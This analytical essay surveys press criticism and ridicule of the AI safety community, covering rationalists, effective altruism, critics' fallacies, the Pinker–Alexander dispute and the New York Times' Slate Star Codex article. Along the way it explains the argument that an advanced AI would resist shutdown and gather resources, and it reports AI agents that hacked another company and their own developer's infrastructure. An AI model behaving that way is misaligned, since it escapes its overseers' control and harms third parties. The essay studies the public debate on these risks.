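# Press criticism of the AI safety community: the charges, the ridicule and the replies

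## Who is criticised, and a short history of the coverage

The AI safety community is a loose group of researchers, non-profits, donors and campaigners who work to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence (AI), especially the harm that could follow if people lost control of it. Journalists have written about them for more than a decade, often with more interest in their money, friends, habits and supposed motives than in their arguments. Critics have called the community a cult and dismissed its warnings as advertising or as a distraction from present problems. They have also traced its campaigns to a few billionaires and, most recently, questioned its loyalty to the United States.

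The central worry is about machines that outperform people at most mental work. AI companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the journalist Garrison Lovely, in Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, describes as technology that can do whatever humans can do, and better. Engineers train such a system rather than writing its goals line by line, and they cannot yet check reliably what it has learned to pursue. If it could outthink its makers and its goals differed slightly from what they wanted, it would have practical reasons to gather resources and to stop anyone from switching it off, since both help with almost any goal. Jesse Singal, in *Will AI Kill You?*, retells the stock illustration, an imaginary machine that turns the whole universe into paperclips, people included, without having anything against people. The worst case is human extinction or a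 permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, and the chance of that is usually called existential risk. Believers disagree about how large the chance is and how soon it comes; the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell told Lovely that the case "isn't about imminence". Sceptics doubt that such systems are near, that intelligence alone confers so much power, or that training would go wrong in this way without anyone noticing in time.

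### The groups and their overlap

Most articles on the subject mention two movements, the rationalists and effective altruism (EA). The rationalists are the community around LessWrong, a website that the self-taught theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009 to teach people to reason better. They have worried about AI from early on. EA tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good with given resources. It began in Oxford at about the same time, and the philosopher Peter Singer, in *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, recalls its founders as a small group of students who wanted to put his 1972 essay on famine into practice. Its first organisation asked people to pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. Singer also cites an estimate by GiveWell, which recommends charities, that the more than $2.6 billion in donations it has directed will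 save over 340,000 lives.

Longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are a key moral priority now, links effective altruists' interest in mosquito nets to their concern about AI. If future generations count as much as the present one, preventing extinction protects more lives than any clinic could, and many effective altruists came to put AI at the top of the list of possible causes. Xataka's *Racionalistas, altruistas eficaces y aceleracionistas* compares the situation to a car heading into a foggy bend, in which the rationalists have studied the map and say there is a cliff, and the effective altruists believe them and pay for the brakes. The comparison is a little simple, but it describes the division of labour fairly well. Much of the money has come from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, through the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until 2025).

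Even careful outlets draw the boundaries between these groups in different places. Singal treats Yudkowsky as the founder of the rationalists and describes EA as an adjacent movement. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) lists Yudkowsky among the effective altruists and reserves the word "safetyists" for researchers and advocates such as Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, is even harder to place. According to Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), people consider him a key figure of EA's early days, but he now keeps his distance from it. In the same article, Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, says that "it would be false to say EA is AI safety". He concedes that AI gets the most emphasis at the moment,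 but says that global health and development have received much more of the money for years.

A safety researcher may be a rationalist, an effective altruist, a longtermist, all of these or none. Hinton came to his view after a career building the technology, and others just have a job in safety. Reed Albergotti (2024) explains in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* that for most of the 2010s "AI safety" was the informal term of a small group worried about catastrophe, and that after ChatGPT it expanded to cover biased algorithms, deepfakes and privacy. Yudkowsky disliked the change and wanted separate names for keeping AI from killing everyone and for making sure banks' software grants loans fairly. Someone who tests a chatbot for bias can now have "safety" in their job title without having any opinion about extinction.

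Even people who share the worry want quite different things, so a criticism that applies to one could easily not apply to another. One October afternoon, a reporter for Marketplace's *Only in San Francisco* (2026) went to a picnic that its organiser had deliberately held in a park between the offices of OpenAI and Anthropic. A couple of dozen people came. Skye Gunasekaran, who researches AI agents at a software company, called safety an engineering problem. Elliot Callender, who had spent more than a month protesting outside OpenAI, strongly disagreed and wants advanced AI development to stop completely. Matthew Khoriaty would settle for heavy regulation and for making companies liable for harm, much as the law might treat the keepers of dangerous animals.

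### The word "doomer"

"Doomer" has become headline writers' usual short term for a person who thinks AI might cause a catastrophe. In the 2000s the word circulated on internet forums about the end of cheap oil, and from 2018 it referred to a cartoon of a young man who had stopped trying. That history makes it an odd fit for people who spend their working lives trying to prevent the catastrophe they fear.

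The label "doomer" also covers several beliefs. *AISafety.info*, a reference site, notes in *What is an "AI doomer"?* that people often use the label as an insult, and distinguishes two views that attract it. One is that extinction through AI is plausible enough to justify some sacrifice to prevent it, which many researchers and heads of AI companies accept. The other is that extinction is highly probable, which is the position of Yudkowsky and colleagues at his Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Amodei has put the chance of things going very badly at 25 per cent and Yudkowsky puts his own figure above 95, a difference that readers cannot see when an article simply calls both men doomers.

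Outsiders seem to use the word "doomer" more than the people it describes, though the evidence for this is mostly impressions. *Some reasons to not say doomer*, a post written for the community, reports that impression. It starts from the assumption that a doomer is someone who puts the probability of catastrophe above about 80 per cent, but an informal poll of party guests produced several other definitions. Its main objection is that the label turns a belief that could change with the evidence into an identity, and people argue badly about their identities. It suggests "AI pessimist" instead. Not everyone in the community objects to the word, however. *Three camps in AI x-risk discussions*, written for the same readers, sorts opinion into dismissers, worriers and doomers and uses all three words as plain description.

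In an interview for Big Technology's *The making of Dario Amodei*, Amodei said he gets "really angry" when someone calls him a doomer who wants to slow things down, because his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later and he knows the value of faster science. Fortune (2025) reported that he also denied, on the same reporter's podcast, that he wanted to control the AI industry. In September 2026 he published an essay that did ask for a slower pace, so the claim that he wants to slow things down now fits him better than it did.

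### An outline of the coverage

The tone and the authorship of the criticism have changed several times, usually after some event outside the argument itself.

- In the 2010s the subject was a curiosity, and experts could wave it off with a joke. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese technology company Baidu, compared fear of killer robots in 2015 to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.
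- In June 2020 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and widely read rationalist blogger, took his site down because *The New York Times* planned to print his real name. The newspaper published its article about him and his readers in February 2021.
- In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, and with it the reputation of its founder Sam Bankman-Fried, until then the best-known donor to EA. A court later convicted him of fraud.
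- ChatGPT, released that same month, made AI front-page news in 2023, when thousands of people signed an open letter that called for a six-month pause and Hinton began to warn in public. That November OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, with the votes of two directors who had ties to EA, and he was back within five days.
- In 2025 the theme reached the White House. After OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users that August, David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, announced that "the Doomer narratives were wrong".
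- In September 2026, after AI agents at OpenAI had hacked another company and the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic with a warning, Amodei and other executives called for a slower pace. The Defense Department replied with the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism".

Early coverage was about people with odd ideas and little influence, but by 2026 much of it was about people who had helped to found leading AI companies. Some of the new hostility is a response to that influence. *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, an editorial from *The Economist* in the Hindustan Times, treats the administration's attacks as a sign of how far the movement has come, then spends half its length criticising the movement itself.

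### Three camps of critics

Journalists and scholars who think the danger is overblown make up the oldest camp, which has at least two wings. Timnit Gebru, who once co-led Google's team on ethical AI, belongs to the wing that wants attention on harm already happening, such as biased hiring software, mass surveillance and the exploitation of workers. The other wing doubts the forecasts. The psychologist Steven Pinker objects that doomers treat intelligence as one quantity that runs from animals through people to an all-knowing machine, when any real system is good at some problems and bad at others and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, and that his argument requires only that this trend continue until machines surpass people.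 This answers the complaint about definitions but is a weaker reply to the point about experiments, which concerns how fast a very intelligent machine could turn its intelligence into power.

Investors and officials who want faster development came later and have far more power. Marc Andreessen, the venture capitalist, argued in a widely read 2023 essay that AI would save the world and that fears of existential risk were overblown. The group also includes Sacks, the startup investor Garry Tan and Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips on which most AI runs. Some of their allies call themselves effective accelerationists, a name that Xataka reports began in 2022 as a parody of effective altruism. They believe that delaying technology causes deaths it would have prevented, and that China will win if America slows down.

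Both camps criticise the AI safety community, but they agree on little else. Gebru's allies want more regulation and tend to think that companies exaggerate what AI can do, while accelerationists want less regulation and expect enormous things of AI. The two camps sometimes use the same words, which can hide these differences. When GPT-5 disappointed, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", a word that AI ethics researchers had used for years. He wanted attention to return to building, whereas they wanted it on the victims of what companies had already built.

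A smaller group of critics are insiders or former insiders, whose complaints are often the best informed. Émile Torres, a philosopher who once defended longtermism, now attacks it as dangerous. Ben Landau-Taylor, a writer who spent years around the rationalists, argued in *Palladium* magazine that lobbyists who convince Washington of AI's importance will get a military programme rather than a halt to AI development. Others regret the community's part in creating the industry. The founders of DeepMind, one of the first modern AI companies, met their first investor at a conference in Yudkowsky's circle, and effective altruists helped to start both OpenAI and Anthropic. *The Economist* thinks they probably accelerated AI by doing so.

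Critics often make opposite accusations. Yáñez-Richards (2026), in *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA*, reports that a White House memo called effective altruism globalist and sectarian, and that Shyam Sankar, an executive at the defence contractor Palantir, likened the obsession with AI safety to Marxism-Leninism. The New Republic, a left-wing American magazine, describes the movement as a philosophy that excuses the wealth of technology billionaires. Trump's officials fear that effective altruists will hold back AI, while other critics blame them for speeding it up.

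Contradictions between different critics prove little, since at most one side need be wrong and the two may have different people in mind. They are a bigger problem when one camp makes both accusations. According to Africanews' *Egyptians speak on the future of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), accelerationists describe the doomers both as a well-financed doomsday "cult" and as a front for companies that want regulation to crush their rivals. These charges are hard to reconcile because cultists believe what they preach, while people running a front don't need to. The Dossier's *AI Doomers Don’t Want to Stop AI. They Want to Control It*, an accelerationist polemic, tries to resolve this by distinguishing hard-line believers in the Bay Area from a corporate wing, led by Anthropic, for which talk of danger is commercially useful. It grants that most doomers are sincere. This version is coherent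 and could be true, but it makes separate claims about two groups, and evidence that a company profits from fear does not show that the protester outside its door is lying or mistaken.

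## How ridicule differs from criticism

A sneer is a passage that invites the reader to look down on people for holding a view but gives no reason to think the view is false. Ordinary usage is looser and covers almost any contemptuous tone. A columnist who writes that people who fear AI are the sort who bring a spreadsheet to a first date is sneering, because the joke would work equally well if they were right. If she writes that these idiots forecast mass unemployment by 2025 and it never came, she is ruder, but she makes a claim readers can check. Members of the AI safety community tend to use the word more loosely than the definition given here, and many of the journalists they apply it to reject the label.

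Good satire contains an argument, even when it resembles a sneer. In 2017 Ben Garfinkel and colleagues published a mock paper which "proved" that no machine could ever be larger than a human being. It parodied the claim that machines cannot surpass human intelligence because intelligence is not a single quantity. In Alexander's retelling, the mock argument is that size cannot be a single quantity either, since some people are tall and thin and others short and fat, while a snake may be dozens of feet long but only inches high. A reader who gets the joke sees the flaw in this reasoning, because a cruise ship is bigger than a person despite these differences in shape. A critic can still reply by showing that intelligence is less like size than Garfinkel and his colleagues suppose.

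An exposé reports what people did, for example who paid for a campaign or how an organisation treated its staff. It can be accurate and important without addressing whether AI is dangerous. Motive attribution explains a claim by the speaker's interests or psychology, and both sides do it. Some people call the warnings about AI a paid influence campaign. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) replies that industry insiders and political groups spread this story for "less-than-pure motives" of their own. He grants that well-funded groups promote the warnings too, and that any powerful interest group deserves scepticism. His facts may well be right, but neither they nor the critics' facts about money can show whether the warnings are true.

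### Ad hominem, the genetic fallacy and Bulverism

An ad hominem argument rejects a claim because of something about the person making it. It may be an insult, an appeal to the speaker's interests or a charge of hypocrisy, such as the complaint that AI researchers who predict disaster still work in the field. A doctor who smokes can still be right about cigarettes. In October 2026 Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, claimed in *AI #189* that the main strategy of AI safety's opponents seemed to be "ad hominem attack" on anyone linked to it. Some of what he had in mind probably is ad hominem, but reporting on a group's money or conduct becomes a fallacy only when someone draws a conclusion from it about AI.

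The genetic fallacy treats a belief's origin as enough to show that it is false. The chemist August Kekulé said he got the idea for benzene's ring structure from a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. That is a ridiculous way to arrive at a chemical theory, but benzene is a ring. A belief's origin does matter when nothing else supports the belief, but even then, learning where it came from only removes a reason to believe it, without giving a reason to believe the opposite.

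It can be fair to question where a warning comes from. In Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the writer is dismayed at how little journalists questioned the source of two warnings, Jacob Coxon's resignation message and one from his Anthropic colleague Evan Hubinger, who put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade above 10 per cent. Much of the coverage assumed that the people who make the technology must know best, and when journalists rely on a source's authority, it is reasonable to ask about the source. The writer also argues that the real counter-argument concerns the framing, not the numbers or probabilities. This argument is weaker, because the framing matters little if the chance really is 10 per cent.

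C. S. Lewis, the Oxford literary scholar and Christian writer, described a related habit in the 1940s and named it Bulverism, after an invented boy called Ezekiel Bulver. At the age of five, Bulver hears his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, and his mother reply that he only says so because he is a man. Bulver concludes that he never needs to refute an opponent, because he can assume the opponent is wrong and explain how he came to be so silly. Lewis answered with the example of a man who believes he has plenty of money in the bank. Studying the man's psychology can't show whether this is wishful thinking. Someone has to add up the figures, and it makes sense to ask why he got the total wrong only if it is wrong. Psychological explanations are also easy to produce for either side, since anyone can say that doomers crave importance or that sceptics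 can't bear to think about death.

### What a motive does to a warning

Motives matter when people have to take someone's word for something, and an invented example helps to show how much. Suppose 100 of 1,000 dams are unsafe. A neutral engineer warns about nine in ten of the unsafe dams and, by mistake, one in ten of the 900 safe ones. She therefore gives 90 correct warnings and 90 false ones. A dam she warns about has a 50 per cent chance of being unsafe, up from 10 per cent before the warning.

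Suppose instead that the engineer owns a repair firm and would warn about a safe dam six times in ten. He still gives 90 correct warnings, but he also gives 540 false ones, so the chance that a dam he warns about is unsafe is 90 out of 630, or about 14 per cent. (In Bayes' rule, the standard formula for such updates, this is 0.1 × 0.9 ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6).) His warning is much weaker evidence than hers, but it still raises the estimate from 10 per cent. A warning from an engineer who warned about every dam would leave the estimate unchanged. A warning would be evidence of safety only if the engineer were more likely to warn about a safe dam than an unsafe one, and the hope of profit does not normally have that effect.

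The same calculation can also give a warning more weight. Suppose there are 100 unsafe dams and 900 safe ones. An engineer who would lose her job by speaking out might warn about only half of the unsafe dams, but about just 2 in 100 of the safe ones. That makes 50 correct warnings and 18 false ones, so her warning would raise the chance that a dam is unsafe to about 74 per cent. It is therefore sensible to ask what a whistleblower gave up. A sacrifice is good evidence that people mean what they say, but sincere people can be wrong often, and the calculation assumes that she rarely makes honest mistakes.

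Warnings also count for more when witnesses reach them independently. If one neutral engineer's warning puts the chance that a dam is unsafe at 50 per cent, a warning from a second neutral engineer raises it to 90 if the second inspected the dam independently, but leaves it at 50 if the second only read the first one's report. The respectable version of the complaint that so many people who fear AI come from the same small social world is that their warnings may not be independent.

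None of this applies if the engineer hands over her measurements for anyone to check, because then nobody needs to trust her. Warnings about AI usually mix argument and testimony. The claim that a machine with almost any goal would have reason to resist shutdown is an argument, and a reader can assess it without knowing who thought of it. A company's account of what an unreleased model did in an internal test is testimony. A researcher's figure of 10 per cent is also largely testimony, because he cannot hand over the years of experience behind it.

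### The case for ridicule, and Cegłowski's talk

Nobody has time to check every claim, and the best defence of ridicule is that it lets people quickly dismiss strange ones, most of which are false. Maciej Cegłowski, a programmer and essayist, developed this defence in *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*, a talk he gave to web developers in Zagreb in October 2016 and published on his site Idle Words. He asked his audience to imagine visitors in funny robes who announce that a UFO will arrive in two years. On what he calls the inside view, you ask how they know, and after an hour they may have persuaded you. On the outside view, you notice the robes, the remote compound and the way they speak in unison, and conclude that they are a cult. Cegłowski took some of this from Alexander, who had described how he used to read crackpot histories and believe each one, then believe the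 rebuttal, until he decided that he was too easy to persuade.

Cegłowski also distrusted people who reach "preposterous conclusions from a long chain of abstract reasoning". Pinker made the same complaint in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), writing that believers start with a couple of assumptions and then add one dubious step after another. Cegłowski counted six premises in the case for a runaway machine intelligence, from the modest claim that thinking minds exist to the bold one that a machine would redesign itself over and over at great speed. If each were 80 per cent likely and independent of the rest, the chance that all six were true would be only 26 per cent, though a listener who accepted every step might end up nearly certain. A one-in-four chance of catastrophe would still be alarming. Multiplying the steps is therefore a good reply to someone who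 is sure of doom, but not to someone who puts the chance at a tenth.

*The Economist* offers a related test in the editorial that the Hindustan Times carried: if an argument leads somewhere intolerable, "it must have a hidden faulty step". This is reasonable in ethics, where firm judgements about particular cases count as evidence. It does not work for forecasts, because a prediction can be intolerable and still be true.

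Unlike most people who mock the subject, Cegłowski kept his arguments about the idea apart from his arguments about its believers, and told the audience which was which. He began with the idea, arguing that nobody can define intelligence well enough to know whether it is a quantity anyone can maximise. Stephen Hawking's brilliance, he said, would not have let him talk a cat into its carrier, and a machine on a server would also have to rely on persuading people. He argued that complex minds probably have complex motives, so a real paperclip maximiser might spend its time writing poems about paperclips. He also said that AI was succeeding because engineers trained fairly simple networks on huge amounts of data, and that the trained networks are opaque, with no obvious part for a machine to improve over a weekend.

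The jokes in this talk come with reasons, which a reader can compare with what has happened since. Data and simple networks did turn out to be the way forward, but they led much further than the talk gave reason to expect. The picture of a machine that can only talk has held up worst. Singal recounts that the OpenAI agents that hacked another company, Hugging Face, in July 2026 had worked out for themselves how to communicate and coordinate. They also hacked OpenAI's own infrastructure.

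Cegłowski then made what he called the outside argument, that belief in superintelligence makes people grandiose, gives atheists a god and several kinds of afterlife, rewards whoever has the most outlandish ideas, and encourages powerful men to behave like the scheming machine they fear. Some of this may be true, and the last point was a useful warning about Silicon Valley. But these are mostly claims about how the belief affects people, and a true belief can also affect people badly.

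Cegłowski's opening example is awkward for the outside view. In 1945 someone asked whether the first atomic test might set fire to the atmosphere, which must have sounded as mad as a claim about UFOs. The physicists at Los Alamos did the calculation instead of laughing it off, and found a satisfactory margin of safety. Cegłowski argued that they could trust the answer because they understood nuclear reactions, whereas nobody understands minds nearly as well. That is a good reason to be unsure about AI, but it hardly justifies feeling safe.

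His admirers did not always keep the two halves separate. Boing Boing (2016) recommended the talk as an explanation of why a "fundamentally evidence-free, fuzzy idea" had won over so many brilliant people. This follows Bulver's method of assuming that an idea is wrong and explaining only why it is popular.

### Hard cases

Ridicule and criticism can appear together, even on a forum devoted to mockery. Members of SneerClub, which has about 1,200 readers and a counterpart on Reddit, gather to mock LessWrong and its neighbours, and the front page says the forum is "not debate club" unless the debate is amusing. In September 2025, however, the member stingpie (2025) called AI safety researchers "dense" and then argued against them for several paragraphs. Stingpie reasoned that a machine with the goal of making paperclips would do better to befriend humanity than to kill it, since people could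 rebuild the machine if something destroyed it. Stingpie also calculated that simulating one human brain in real time would require moving about 40 petabytes of data a second, thousands of times what the best supercomputer can manage, and concluded that superintelligence will not arrive this century.

Another member replied that believers do not expect AI to copy the brain, just as engineers did not have to copy muscle to build a steam engine stronger than an elephant. But this member too suspected that intelligence was a special case. Neither of stingpie's arguments is strong, because a very capable machine might build its own repair crew, and nobody is trying to build AI by simulating neurons one at a time. Both are still arguments rather than sneers, despite the contempt around them.

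Josh Marshall mixes mockery with restraint in a September 2026 column for Talking Points Memo, the American political site he founded. He calls the rationalists "dorks" and sets out to show that effective altruism, rationalism and longtermism (which he abbreviates to ERL), at least in their popular versions, are a mix of "absurd and nonsensical ideas". His latest example of how many people in the AI world come from these movements is Coxon, who spent his formative years in London's rationalist subculture. Marshall admits that he doesn't know enough to give definitive answers about AI, and says that the presence of so many doomers in that world gives him "a lot of pause". He adds that "we can't go from ERL is absurd to AI is fine".

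Marshall's "dorks" line is a petty sneer, but the rest of what he writes is roughly how someone who cannot assess the danger directly should respond. He trusts the people warning about AI less and notices that many of them learned their views in the same place. He also says their oddity is not evidence that AI is safe, and he would be much harder to defend if he had left that out.

*The Economist* complains that critics of AI doomerism "find it easier to play the nerd than the ball", a football metaphor for going after the person. It calls the talk of fanatics and cultists too crude and credits effective altruists with predicting how fast AI would progress. Later in the same editorial, it brings up the nuns whom French revolutionaries executed and Lenin's confidence that he knew the workers' interests better than the workers did. It supports this comparison, which can look like a personal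 attack, by arguing that people who believe they act for trillions can justify harming a few. It uses the comparison to argue about who should control AI, not to suggest that AI is harmless.

*What If We Could Have A Future?*, published in the American sports and culture site Defector, switches between insults, claims about motives and arguments almost line by line. It sneers at people who discuss the dangers of AI as "the most exhausting humans who ever lived". Its remark that "Autocorrect will not be exterminating humanity" sounds like a reason but gives the reader very little to check. It then suggests marketing and ego as possible motives. But it also makes a real argument, that most insiders who warn of extinction go on building AI and want the public to treat its arrival as inevitable and discuss only how it should happen, when people could decide together not to permit it at all. Amodei's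 call that month for a slower pace counts somewhat against this description of what insiders want. The political point is still serious, and it would be even stronger if the danger were real.

### Pinker against Alexander

In 2026 Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander, who had been on good terms, quarrelled in public over both the substance and the manners of the AI debate. After *The New York Times* wrote about Alexander in 2021, Pinker defended him in a post that called a typical Alexander essay "deeper, better reasoned, better referenced" and regretted that the newspaper could see him only through its "political & cultural obsessions". But they had disagreed about AI for years, and Pinker was already mixing objections with jabs in 2023, when he wrote that people who fear AI share "a bad epistemic habit (not to mention membership)" with parts of the rationalist and EA communities. Objecting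 to the habit, which is relying on long chains of dubious steps, criticises their reasoning, whereas mentioning membership only points out whom they know.

In September 2026 some of Pinker's social media posts frustrated Alexander so much that he challenged Pinker to a public debate. Many podcasters and debating societies offered to host it, and Alexander later apologised for the pestering Pinker had also received. Pinker declined because he thought live debates were confrontational and bad at finding the truth. He replied instead in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, which the online magazine Quillette published on 26 September. He apologised for any offence his posts had inadvertently caused, denied that they were personal attacks, and listed four arguments against the doomers' scenarios for Alexander to answer.

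According to *哈佛大学心理学家* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, Pinker also admitted in the letter that he had underestimated how capable language models would become and had not expected companies to release products so recklessly. He takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and unconstrained AI agents seriously, and wants careful safety engineering with independent oversight, accountability and human control. He complains that doomsday scenarios contribute nothing to this, and that stories like the paperclip maximiser confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate. He found it ironic that many of the people driving the race to release AI came from the community that had warned about it.

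Alexander's reply was much ruder. He agreed that debates are bad for truth-seeking, but said he had wanted one as a substitute for a duel, since California law forbids him to challenge Pinker to one. He called Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable" and imagined reading it back to him on a stage and watching him squirm. This is plainly personal, but Alexander labelled it as such and promised to answer the arguments before "directly impugning your honor".

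The argument with the most evidence on both sides is about whether intelligence is one thing that can keep growing. Alexander observes that each GPT model has been smarter than the last. To support this, he cites research on rats, primates and birds in which animals that are good at one mental task tend to be good at others. He also cites a study by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which, he says, a single factor explained about 80 per cent of the variation in AI models' test scores. He grants that current models are better than people at some tasks and worse at others, but expects them to keep improving until they surpass people even at their weakest tasks.

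Pinker had given a partial answer years earlier. In *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence as a "Magical Potion"*, Hanania quotes him comparing general intelligence to a consumer magazine's overall rating of cars. Cars with more powerful engines may well have better sound systems too, so the rating is meaningful, but it doesn't explain how engines work, and Pinker thinks it is fantasy to extrapolate from it to a "supervehicle". His point about mechanism is good, but it is weaker as an argument against a forecast, because a score that has risen with each new generation gives some reason to expect another rise, whatever the mechanism.

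Alexander also went through Pinker's old predictions. In 2022, when models could not work out that two trophies and another make three, Pinker guessed that larger models would not overcome such failures. In 2023, models still could not tell that someone alive in the morning and the evening was alive in the afternoon, and Pinker wrote, "I doubt it will improve exponentially". GPT-4 got the trophy question right. Bringing this up is fair, though it may look like a personal attack, because a forecaster's record affects how far to trust his next forecast. The record does not affect Pinker's arguments, which could be right even after years of bad guesses.

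The standard reply to the point about domination is that a machine would have practical reasons to resist shutdown, even without a lust for anything. In 2022 commenters on the thread *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* objected to Pinker's phrase "alpha-male lust for domination" because they thought he had missed this argument. The paperclip story does assume a machine that pursues one goal without limit, as IT之家 explains in a note, and sceptics would do better to attack that assumption.

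According to the same site, Alexander puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 20 per cent and wants better safety research and an international agreement to slow development. Pinker thinks the danger is exaggerated, but his demand for independent oversight and human control is close to some of what Alexander's allies ask for. They disagree more about whether talking about extinction helps to achieve such oversight and control.

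Alexander had once given better advice than he followed here. In an old essay, which a collection of quotations preserves under the heading *Steven Pinker*, he told readers who had lost all respect for Pinker over his views on AI that respect was the wrong thing to worry about. Pinker was "a black box who occasionally spits out ideas, opinions, and arguments", and their job was to evaluate those. By the autumn of 2026 the quarrel had drawn in other people. Shapira spent a segment of his podcast episode *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright* on whether Pinker owed the public a debate. Pinker returned to the subject that November with *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, a long article on intelligence, consciousness and the difference between AI safety and AI doom.

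## Criticism by association and by ancestry

Much of the hostile writing about the AI safety community makes its ideas seem suspect by linking the community to disreputable people or movements. Some journalists report that its members read, befriend or take money from racists or enemies of democracy. Other critics trace the dream of superhuman machines back to eugenics, the movement that tried to improve the human race by controlling who had children.

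Both inferences need an extra premise. An argument from association works only if the link in question is much more common among people who hold the bad view than among people who don't. Funding a racist magazine for years meets that condition, but having once met its editor at a party doesn't. An argument from ancestry works only if the later idea has kept whatever was wrong with the earlier one and still depends on it. Chemistry, for example, grew out of alchemy and kept some of its equipment, but not the belief that lead could be turned into gold in a flask. Without that premise, an argument from ancestry is an example of the genetic fallacy. Even when an argument of either kind succeeds, it is usually evidence about people's values, and a conclusion about AI needs further argument.

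### The New York Times and Slate Star Codex

The best-known case of criticism by association concerns Slate Star Codex, the blog that Scott Alexander wrote under his first and middle names while working as a psychiatrist. In 2020 Cade Metz, a technology reporter at *The New York Times*, began an article about the blog and its readers. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had given Metz many hours of help, wrote in *Pseudonymity as a trivial concession to genius* that the article was going to be positive. But Metz had found Alexander's surname and told him the newspaper would print it.

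Alexander objected that psychiatrists try to keep patients from knowing much about them personally, and that his patients would now be able to read his opinions on everything. He had also received death threats. That June he deleted the blog and replaced it with a post condemning the newspaper. By his count, 513,000 people read the post. About 8,000 people signed a petition on his behalf. Metz later wrote that he and his editor woke to a torrent of online abuse, and that the blog's readers had shared his address and phone number on Twitter.

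There are good reasons for a rule against anonymity. Jackson (2020), in *Why is the New York Times threatening to reveal blogger Scott Alexander's true identity?*, explains that the newspaper allows anonymous sources only as a last resort, and that anonymity often lets paid spokespeople spin a story without consequences. But he points out that such rules are mainly for people who comment on something other than themselves, and Alexander was the subject. The newspaper had also made exceptions. According to Reason's *The New York Times's Inconsistent Standards Drove Slate Star Codex To Self-Cancel*, it had recently identified a host of the socialist podcast Chapo Trap House only as "Virgil Texas", although his real name was easy to find too. Reason suspected sloppiness more than political bias. It thought Alexander was being overdramatic about his safety but reasonable in his concern for his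 patients.

Metz gave his own account in March 2024, in an interview with Zack M. Davis, a rationalist blogger who told him the article had not been good. Metz said that Alexander was influential, and that the newspaper leaves out facts about influential people only when it has a really good reason, such as someone being in a war zone. The ethics of psychiatry, he said, were "his issue, not mine". Finding the name had taken Metz less than five minutes, and he thought a newspaper that left out something so obvious would be failing at its job. But if curious readers can find the name that easily, printing it does little for them, and it also reveals the name to patients who would never have looked for it.

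*The Framers and the Framed* (2021), an essay on the blog The Scholar's Stage by one of the petition's organisers, complains that people on both sides were treating half a dozen separate questions as one. Someone can think that Alexander expected too much privacy and also that the article misrepresented him, or that it misrepresented him without any ill will. The essay sides firmly with Alexander on the name, because a psychiatrist should not have patients who are also fans or enemies. It doubts that he could have kept his psychiatric work and his blogging apart for ever, but argues that he should have been the one to decide when to choose between them.

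### Was the article accurate?

The article, "Silicon Valley's Safe Space", came out on 13 February 2021. By then Alexander had left his job and relaunched the blog as Astral Codex Ten under his real name, Scott Siskind. Metz presented the old blog as the centre of the rationalist community and a way to understand how Silicon Valley thinks. He quoted the economist David Friedman, a regular commenter, who said that an unusually wide range of people could talk civilly there. Metz added that these people included white supremacists and neo-fascists. He also connected Alexander to Peter Thiel, an investor who had backed Trump, and to the neoreactionaries, a small group of writers who reject democracy.

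The passage that caused the most anger concerned Charles Murray, co-author of *The Bell Curve*, a 1994 book that proposed a link between race and IQ. Metz identified Murray by that book and wrote that Alexander had "aligned himself with" him in one post. He added that in another post Alexander had pointed out Murray's belief that Black people "are genetically less intelligent than white people".

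Alexander's reply, *Statement on New York Times Article*, quotes the post in question. In it he had agreed with Murray that nobody was going to turn a 55-year-old Kentucky trucker into a programmer, and that a guaranteed basic income would help such people more. Alexander summarises this as agreeing that poverty is bad, which understates it a little, since the same paragraph discusses how far heredity explains differences between classes. But the paragraph doesn't mention race. Metz had placed two accurate sentences side by side to suggest that Alexander shared Murray's view of Black people, which neither sentence supports. The argument from association fails because people with all sorts of opinions about race support a basic income.

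Aaronson (2021), in *A grand anticlimax*, thought the whole article worked this way. He found no false statements in it, but he found that it steadily insinuated bad motives through word choice and omission. For example, Metz wrote that the blog "vanished" when he approached its author, which sounds like a conman leaving town, when Alexander had immediately and publicly explained himself. The article never mentioned that several rationalists had been right about covid-19 early on, although Metz had told Aaronson that this was part of what had first interested him.

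Reason's *What The New York Times' Hit Piece on Slate Star Codex Says* found something close to a plain error. Metz compared Alexander's writing on women in technology to a memo by James Damore, whom Google had fired, and said the memo blamed the shortage of women on "biological differences, not anything else". Damore had written that biology "may in part explain" it. Friedman also complained that the sentence about white supremacists came between two quotations from him, so a careless reader would assume he had said it.

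Some of the defence was careless too. Both Aaronson and Reason excused Alexander's link to the philosopher Nick Land by saying that Land was then known mainly for writing about AI and had not yet become a neoreactionary. But Land had published his neoreactionary essay *The Dark Enlightenment* in 2012, a year before Slate Star Codex began. A better defence is that bloggers link to people they disagree with. Alexander had written 30,000 words condemning one of the right-wing figures Metz connected him with.

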